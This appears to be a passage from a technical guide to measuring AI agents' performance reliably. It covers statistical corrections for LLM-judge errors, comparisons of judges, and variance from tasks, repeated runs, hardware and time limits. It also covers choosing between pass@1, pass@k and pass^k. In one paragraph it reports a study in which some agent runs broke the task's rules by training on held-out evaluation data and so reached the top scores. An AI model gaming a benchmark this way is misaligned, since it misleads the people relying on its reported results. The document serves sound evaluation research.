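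Estimating $r$ and $f$ also adds uncertainty. If the judge grades $n$ runs, and people label $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures separately, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r-f}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\, r(1-r)}{m_1}}.$$

Grading more runs with the judge reduces only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. Dividing by $r-f$ enlarges all three, so the correction is useless if the judge passes failures almost as often as successes.

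### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating recall and the false-pass rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the formula above. For agent B, it could work as follows:

1. People label a random sample of 100 runs and find 55 successes.
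2. The judge grades the same 100 runs and passes 61, so it is too generous by 6 percentage points.
3. The judge grades another 1,000 runs that nobody has labelled and passes 607, or 60.7%.
4. The evaluator subtracts the 6 points and gets 54.7%.

In 100 of A's runs, people might find 60 successes while the judge passes 58. If the judge then passes 580 of another 1,000 runs, A's estimated success rate is 58% + 2% = 60%, and A ranks first again.

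A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on unlabelled runs} - \text{judge's average on labelled runs}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the method above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to success.

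The next table gives the example's standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the formulas in these papers. The calculations assume that each agent has 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs, and that all runs are independent.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Correction with $r$ and $f$ | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
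| PPI++ | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

In this example, the correction with $r$ and $f$ measures A's lead less precisely than the 100 human labels alone, so the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts per agent do not help. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction, and Chen and colleagues prove that this is always true in large samples. But even PPI++ has a standard error as large as the 5-point lead. Halving that error would take about 400 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled runs per agent.

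Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to be representative of the rest. Suppose the labelled runs come from easier tasks, on which B succeeds 80% of the time. The judge would pass 77% of those runs and seem too strict by 3 points, so the evaluator would wrongly raise B's score to 63.75%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction with $r$ and $f$ because it still works if the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled runs. However, those rates may differ between easy and hard tasks, so labelling a random sample of the actual runs is safer with either method.

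### How the corrections perform on real verdicts

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the corrections on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the true accuracy of the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points higher than that of Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($r-f$ was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

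| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| $r$ and $f$, shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| $r$ and $f$, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error far worse. The change is the size expected if Qwen's error rates were used for both models, since −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated a lead three times the true one, and its interval excludes the true value.

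The results on mathematics questions were less extreme. The two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them. Even so, the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points. PPI++ estimated the difference at 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. Fiedler recommends publishing $r-f$ for each model with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when $r-f$ is low or differs between models.

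Lee and colleagues tested whether correcting for a judge's errors restores the right order. They used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chat models gave the better answer, and ranked six models by how often they won. For each judge, they split the data at random 100 times, using part of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors and the rest to test the ranking.

| Judge | Share of votes for estimating errors | Exact order without correction | Exact order with correction |
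|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Without correction, Gemini never produced the right order, but its average Kendall's τ was 0.867, equivalent to one wrong pair out of 15. The correction often fixed such a pair but also introduced new errors, so the average τ rose only to 0.891. GPT-4.1 was already nearly right, and correcting it with few votes made its results worse. Its uncorrected result fell to 61% in the last row because fewer votes remained for the ranking.

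These results come from chat models and exam answers, and agents' runs may be harder to judge. They still suggest that an evaluator should publish the corrected score and its interval alongside the raw score, and should not assume that the corrected ranking is better.

### Replacing the judge

A cheaper check is to have a second judge grade the same runs. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARE-bench*, a benchmark in which agents continue real research projects. The benchmark scores each of its 75 tasks with a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items. They compared 9,874 verdicts from a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge's verdicts on the same items.

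| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.72. But in 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek failed. If Qwen was always right, DeepSeek rejected 7.5% of the items that agents had satisfied. If DeepSeek was always right, Qwen accepted 37% of the items that agents had not satisfied. The study has no human labels for these items, so either could be true.

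On 20 tasks, the two judges' rankings of seven models by share of items passed differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair, a rank correlation of 0.964. Both judges ranked GPT-6.1-Sol first, as did the benchmark's usual judge, GLM-5.3. Judges agreed somewhat less on rankings by the share of tasks with every item passed, with an average correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for rankings by share of items passed.

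*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 systems on 120 office tasks taken from employees' real requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge, and other models rescored the same work. Capable judges kept strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the middle of the ranking was less stable, especially for work such as slides and web pages that the judge assessed from images. The judges also used different scales, so a leaderboard should not mix their scores.

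*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 as judges of finance agents. The judges scored qualities such as accuracy and clarity on three kinds of task. Their average scores differed significantly in 18 combinations of quality and task type, and GPT-5.2 scored lower in 14 of those. Its clarity scores were about 0.10 to 0.13 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is larger than the 0.09 gap between the two systems with the best clarity scores, Microsoft's Finance Agent and GPT 5.5.

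This difference would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every agent, but the study can't show whether it was, because the second judge rescored only Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Pauli and colleagues nevertheless state that the ranking is robust to the choice of judge. Supporting that claim would require rescoring at least one other agent.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. If a second judge accepted the same 25% of B's failures as the first, the two would agree perfectly and both would put B first. An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge, and a second judge may believe the same account.

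Zhong and colleagues found that, for work assessed from images, scores from Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT-5.4 judge had a rank correlation of 0.87 over 1,428 cases. But when people scored 24 such cases, the correlation between their scores and Sonnet's was −0.26. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.2, so Sonnet's scores may have been unrelated to the human ones. The interval does rule out agreement close to as strong as that between the two judges. On text, the correlation between Sonnet's scores and people's was 0.79.

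Replacing the judge can show that a ranking depends on one model's preferences. If the order stays the same, the evaluator still needs human labels to find out whether that order is right.

### Changed formatting and planted faults

An evaluator can detect some flaws in a judge without labelling new runs. One way is to take a run with a known verdict and change something irrelevant, such as the spacing or wording, which should leave the verdict the same. Another is to plant a mistake in a passing run, which should change the verdict to a fail. Reactions to irrelevant changes matter for rankings because language models have their own habits of layout and style, so a judge that reacts to these will have different error rates for different agents.

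*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates such tests and reports results for four judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, contain chat responses to dangerous requests. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
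|---|---|---|
| None (repeated judging) | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing or indentation, three versions | 50% to 62% | 73% to 83% |
| Same content in other words | 72% | 58% |
| Longer, with the same content | 77% | 65% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than rewording does, which is true on HarmBench but not on FORTRESS, where rewording disturbs them more. Judges often missed the expected verdict even on unchanged responses (first row), so a score of 50% doesn't mean that new spacing changed half the verdicts. Each benchmark had only about ten original responses, so these figures are better evidence that layout can affect verdicts than of how large the effect is.

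The agent experiment used AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. One language model planned changes to a trajectory and another edited the agent's messages, either to break the scoring criteria or to satisfy them. There were 16 edited trajectories of each kind.

| Judge | Planted violations detected | Compliant runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
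| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Best panel of three | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude and Gemini were both 81% accurate overall, but Claude missed more violations and Gemini rejected more compliant runs. The samples are too small to rank the four judges with confidence.

These tests still need human review. A reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 trajectories with planted violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with adding the violations. Only 2 of the 16 compliant trajectories needed changes.

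*Time to REFLECT* (2026) builds similar tests for research agents. Each test pairs a run without a particular fault with a copy that has it, and a good judge should prefer the clean run. The judge can then be tested without deciding how good a long report is overall. But a judge can rank the pair correctly and still pass both runs. If the pass mark is 0.7 and the judge scores the clean run 0.9 and the faulty one 0.8, the fault has no effect on the agent's pass rate. If a leaderboard uses pass-or-fail verdicts, an evaluator should therefore check those too.

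Extreme cases are a quick first test of a judge. Before releasing a task, Lin and colleagues give their judge an empty submission and one that looks complete but has false content. The empty submission should score near zero, and the false one should score clearly below real agents' work.

Correcting agents' scores requires labels on their actual runs. The share of planted faults that a judge misses can't be used as the $f$ in the correction formula, because agents' real failures may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a test designer thinks of. Planted faults are still useful for rejecting a bad judge.

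### Judges that check a list of criteria

Many judges check a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good result should meet. Small error rates on single criteria can add up when a run has to meet all of them. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a run meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect run with 16 criteria then passes with a probability of

$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72.$$

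The judge is right on 98% of the satisfied criteria, but its recall for whole runs is only 72%. In ARE-bench, 47 of the best agent's 76 failed runs missed only one or two items, so their results depended on just one or two verdicts. Evaluators who rank agents by fully successful runs should therefore check the judge on whole runs as well as on single criteria.

The statistical correction is also more complicated when people label single criteria but the score belongs to a whole run. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in web search, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. The standard method can't handle this, so the paper reformulates the method. An evaluator of agents can avoid the problem by having people label every criterion of each sampled run, which gives a human verdict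 on the whole run.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for judges that check rubrics, which draws on four existing benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics and OctoBench. The paper reports how judges perform on different kinds of criteria and whether they err by wrongly rejecting criteria, which lowers the scores of good runs, or by wrongly accepting them, which hides failures.

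Consistency is a weaker test of a judge than agreement with experts. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked the same criteria eight times, and its verdicts were consistent on 97.2% of them. Because consistent verdicts can still be wrong, the researchers also compared four judge models with experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts most closely.

### Panels of judges

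Several judges can vote on each run. If three judges each err on 10% of runs and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, it is still wrong on 10%.

The limited evidence from the AgentHarm test is closer to the second case. Even the best of the possible three-judge panels only matched the 90.6% accuracy of GPT-4o or Llama alone, and it cost more to run than either. But 32 trajectories are too few to show that panels don't help in general, and these two judges each made only three errors that a panel could correct.

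A panel may be more useful for finding runs that people should review, because when the judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The evaluator should also review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, or mistakes that all the judges share will go unnoticed.

### Whether judges favour their own models

A judge might prefer work by agents that use its own model or another from the same company, which would raise $f$ or $r$ for those agents only. Pauli and colleagues cite earlier research that found this self-preference in language models. They can't rule it out in their own ranking, where the judge, GPT-5.2, put GPT 5.5 ahead of both Claude systems.

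In their comparison of judges, GPT-5.2 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 with answers from a Claude model, but the comparison doesn't show why. GPT-5.2 may be strict with every model, or Opus may be lenient towards Claude models. Telling these explanations apart requires both judges to score agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, if GPT-5.2 scored a GPT agent 4 points lower than Opus did and a Claude agent 10 points lower, general strictness would explain only 4 of the 10 points.

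Even the other 6 points would not prove favouritism, because Claude's work might contain more of the faults that GPT-5.2 notices and Opus overlooks, in which case GPT-5.2 would be right. Only a comparison with human labels can distinguish favouritism from a real difference in faults. MobileJudgeBench, which has such labels, found no consistent favouritism.

Other rankings suggest that any self-preference is too weak to decide first place. In EnterpriseClawBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold came first with 0.663, while systems using Sonnet reached at most about 0.64. In ARE-bench, the judge was GLM-5.3, and GLM-5.3-Flash came fifth of seven. Self-preference may still have had a smaller effect, such as reducing GPT-5.5's lead in EnterpriseClawBench.

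The safest choice is a judge from a company with no agent in the ranking. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can label extra runs by the agents that share the judge's model family and compare the judge's error rates on those runs and on other agents' runs.

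## Repeating runs and estimating the error in a score

Even if the scorer makes no mistakes, repeating an evaluation gives different scores, for reasons that each need their own remedy. The evaluator might draw different tasks, an agent might take a different route through the same task, and the machines might have less memory or a slower network.

| Source of variation | More tasks | More runs per task | Fixed machine resources |
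|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the evaluator drew | Reduce it | No effect | No effect |
| Differences between runs of one task | Reduce it | Reduce it | Remove only the part that machines cause |
| Memory, processors and time limits | No effect | No effect if the limits stay the same | Give every agent the same conditions |

Adding tasks also reduces run-to-run variation, because good luck on one task tends to offset bad luck on another. Repeating runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, because an agent that happens to suit those tasks will have that advantage in every run.

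### The error in one score

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once each and solves 80% of them. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 80% ± 3.5 points. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

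Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance behind this error into two parts. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each,

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{V_{task} + V_{run}/K}{n}.$$

$V_{task}$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and $V_{run}$ measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $V_{run}$ is twice $V_{task}$. Running every task twice then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running every task four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

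A common mistake is to count five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, reports that intervals calculated from individual attempts are typically about 1.5 times too narrow. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging the runs of each task and calculating the error from those averages.

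Other evaluators repeat the whole benchmark and publish only the spread of the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for this, because intervals based on that spread do not account for the choice of tasks. Such intervals are correct only if no other tasks matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

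### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Agents A and B attempt the same 500 tasks once each, with these results:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 365 | 40 |
| A fails | 30 | 65 |

Agent A scores 81% and agent B scores 79%, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{2} \times 1.8 = 2.5$ points, and the 95% interval for the difference is 2 ± 5 points.

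A *paired comparison* uses the difference on each task instead. It is +1 on the 40 tasks that only A solves, −1 on the 30 that only B solves and 0 on the other 430. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{70/500 - 0.02^2}{500}} \approx 0.0167,$$

so the interval is 2 ± 3.3 points, or −1.3 to 5.3. It is a third narrower because tasks that are easy or hard for both agents no longer add to the error. It still includes zero, so A's lead could be chance. With 70 tasks on which the agents disagree, A would need to win at least 44 to 26 before the interval excluded zero.

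Readers often have only the published scores, but they can still use these to estimate the error in the difference between two agents. Wang compared pairs of agents on SWE-bench Verified and many other benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For two agents near 80% on 500 tasks, this approximation gives ± 3.5 points, close to the ± 3.3 calculated from the full results.

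### Planning for the lead that matters

A *power calculation* gives the number of tasks or runs needed to detect a lead of a chosen size. Evaluators commonly want an 80% chance of detecting the lead and accept a 5% risk of reporting one when the agents are equal. Let $V_{task}$ now be the variance between tasks in A's true advantage, and $V_{run}$ the two agents' run-to-run variances added together. The number of tasks needed to detect a lead $\delta$ is

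$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{V_{task} + V_{run}/K}{\delta^2}.$$

In the example, the two variances add up to 0.14, so detecting a 2-point lead from single runs would take about 2,700 tasks. The next table splits this total into 0.04 from tasks and 0.10 from runs. The split is invented, but Wang found that run-to-run variation usually exceeds task variation in paired comparisons.

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval | Lead detected 80% of the time |
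|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ± 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 5 | ± 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 500 | Unlimited | ± 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 1 | ± 1.5 | 2.1 |

Five runs per task help a lot here, but no number of runs on these 500 tasks would be enough to detect a 2-point lead. Before running anything, the evaluator should set $\delta$ to the smallest lead that would change a decision.

### Tasks from the same source

These formulas assume independent tasks. Tasks that share a source, such as a code repository, a website or a template, may be easy or hard together, so ten of them can carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each source supplies $m$ tasks and results within a source have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

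$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Miller found that grouping questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Whether to group tasks by repository when estimating the error depends on the claim. SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, and counts published by Yu and colleagues show that 231 of its 500 tasks come from Django. An evaluator who wants to describe performance on these 12 projects can hold each project's share of the tasks fixed and need not group them. To generalise to other projects, the evaluator has to treat each repository as one draw.

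*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) finds that differences between repositories account for a median of 3.4% of the variance in results. This small share matters because Django's size raises the effective $m$ to about 129, which increases the variance of the score about fivefold and widens an interval of ± 3.5 points to roughly ± 8. Adjusting for task difficulty removes about two thirds of the repository effect.

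The effect on rankings can be much smaller. The leader of a long table has probably been lucky, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much of the top score on SWE-bench Verified is due to luck. The estimate was 1.12 points with independent tasks and 1.16 with correlated tasks within each repository. The two figures are probably close because a difficult repository lowers every agent's score, which mostly cancels in a comparison. For a paired comparison, $\rho$ should therefore be the correlation of the differences between agents' scores.

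The choice of groups can also affect whether one model's lead over another is distinguishable from chance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models among the top ten on a set of exam questions. Four of the nine pairs were too close to distinguish when the questions were treated as independent, five when they were grouped into half-subjects, and all nine when they were grouped by difficulty. Evaluators should choose the groups based on how they collected the tasks, before they see the results.

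### How much identical runs differ

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lead came from one task, where the difference was 0.300. After three new runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero.

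Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the largest study of this variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, where *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

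Rounding and the way servers batch requests change a model's output even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. Qwen3-32B in the scaffold R2E-Gym scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0, and none of the six pairings varied less at temperature 0 than at the normal setting.

Small differences grow because each token affects all later ones. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of Django code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

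Lowering the temperature can also change the ability under test. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored 31.4% in a minimal scaffold at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. This result supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of the full benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement:

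| Standard deviation between runs | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest) | 2 runs | 8 runs |
| 1.5 points (median) | 9 runs | 36 runs |
| 1.8 points (highest) | 13 runs | 51 runs |

These counts are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so they leave out the error from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so about half the variance must come from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run error from 1.5 points to 0.5, but the error from the choice of tasks stays at about 1.5. Comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels part of that error.

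Some companies care about an agent's performance on one recurring job rather than on a benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on improving a program that predicts late flights. Each of the six pairings of three scaffolds and two models was run 52 times, and each resulting program was scored by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages.

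When two scaffolds on the same model were compared by their average score over three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Telling two scaffolds on one model apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures use the largest gap found on each of two models, so smaller gaps would need more runs.

Ranking pairings by their best run would have been even worse. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and the seven highest scores all came from these runs. The study shows how unreliable a few runs can be on one task, but its run counts don't apply to other tasks.

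### Memory limits and crashes

Repeating runs on the same machines doesn't show how much those machines affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks each specify an amount of memory and processing power. Each run takes place in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own resources. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the specified amount and stopped it as soon as it used more, so even a brief peak in memory could end a run. The official leaderboard used a more lenient system.

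Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit.

| Change in resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No change beyond chance |
| From 3× to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| From 1× to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points |

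Up to about 3×, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs saved from crashing would have failed anyway. Above 3×, fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 of the almost 4 points gained. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they write any code. Models that write the mathematics themselves need far less.

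A low resource limit favours agents that use few resources, and a high one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction on several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. The experiment shows that resources change scores, which makes it plausible that they also change the ranking of agents, but it does not demonstrate this. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

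Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing resources for each task and a separate, higher limit, with the two close enough that any difference between scores at the two levels could be due to chance. It advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until evaluators publish and match their settings.

### Time limits

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because they ran out of time. With GPT 5.4, the Codex scaffold led Terminus-2 by about 20 points under the normal limits. When both had 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and with GPT 5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Codex's lead came mostly from speed rather than greater capability, so it matters much more to a buyer with a deadline than to one who leaves jobs running overnight.

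Official Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions are not allowed to change the time, memory or processor limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), but conditions can still vary under identical limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that slow responses from the model's server use up the agent's time, and that running several tasks at once slows the downloads most tasks need. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. Spreading the runs over several days and alternating between agents keeps slow periods from affecting only one agent.

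### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method, and the researcher who wrote Anthropic's study ran the calibration. According to the Terminal-Bench team, the tasks were first run with far more resources than they needed, and settings were then chosen that left the final scores unaffected. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

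The new limits reduced timeouts and errors compared with version 3.0, but not equally for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Because the limits are so generous, the score barely reflects speed, and a buyer who needs quick results has to look at running times separately.

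The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every recent model solved them in all five attempts. The version number now shows how to treat older results. If the first digit changes, for instance after new resource limits, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to rescore saved runs, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

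### Dividing a fixed budget between tasks and runs

If new tasks cost nothing to prepare, the evaluator should run each task once and spend the whole budget on more tasks. For $B$ runs per agent, the variance of a paired difference is

$$\frac{K V_{task} + V_{run}}{B},$$

which is smallest when $K = 1$. This is why 2,500 tasks run once gave a narrower interval than 500 tasks run five times.

New tasks do cost something, because someone has to write and check them. If preparing a task costs $c$ times as much as running it once with both agents, the best number of runs per task is

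$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{V_{run}}{V_{task}}}.$$

With the variances assumed above and a task that costs as much as ten such runs, $K$ is $\sqrt{10 \times 2.5} = 5$. When nobody can add tasks to a benchmark, the simpler rule is to run every task once, then spend the remaining money on repeats.

Running each task once gives a valid interval for the average score, but the evaluator can't tell from it how much of the error comes from runs ($V_{run}$). Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest repeating a random subset of tasks. With 880 coding problems and a budget of 1,100 answers, they run every problem once and 220 of them a second time. They use these answers to estimate the score that five runs of all 880 problems would give. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals for that score were narrower than those from spreading the answers at random,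 by a median of 30.6%. The intervals don't include the error from the choice of problems.

Running fewer tasks to save money works only on some benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find the share of tasks that reproduces the full benchmark's choice between two agents. The subset had to include every repository or domain, lead to the wrong choice in at most 5% of cases and leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. The study measures agreement with the full benchmark's ranking, which can itself be due to chance when two agents are only a few tasks apart.

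The rule also assumes that new tasks are as varied as the old ones, and it applies only to average success rates. To find out whether an agent solves the same task every time, the evaluator has to repeat tasks, even if the budget then covers fewer different tasks.

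## Choosing the headline metric

An evaluator who has run every task several times must still choose one metric to rank the agents. The metric can be the average success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once, or the share it completes every time. The choice can change which agent ranks first.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimates are

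$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. With three successes in five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. One pair contains only failures and three contain only successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. Using the observed success rate of 60% as if it were the true one would give 84% and 36%. On average, that shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

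The evaluator calculates these figures for each task and then averages them over the tasks. The order of these steps matters. In a hypothetical example, agent X solves each task in 70% of attempts, while agent Y always solves 65% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Y | 65% | 65% | 65% |

X's pass@4 is $1-0.3^4 = 0.99$ and its pass^4 is $0.7^4 = 0.24$. Y's result on a task never changes, so its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 65%. X leads on pass@1 and pass@4, but Y leads on pass^4, and also on pass^2, by 65% to 49%. If the evaluator averaged success rates across tasks before taking the fourth power, Y would get 18% and X would wrongly come first.

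Pass@1 suits work where the agent gets one attempt and all failures are about equally harmful. In 1,000 customer requests, X fails about 300 times and Y about 350, so an airline that only wants fewer failures should choose X.

Pass@k suits work where something, such as a program's test suite, can identify a successful attempt. It also suits tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. A user who allows four attempts and stops at the first success needs an average of 1.4 attempts per task with X and about 2 with Y, because Y uses all four on every task it can't solve. But a user who can't tell which attempt succeeded can't get the 99% success rate.

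Pass^k suits a recurring job that has to work every time, such as a nightly update of accounts. It also favours agents like Y, whose failures are predictable. The evaluator should choose k to match the intended use, because a larger k increases Y's advantage.

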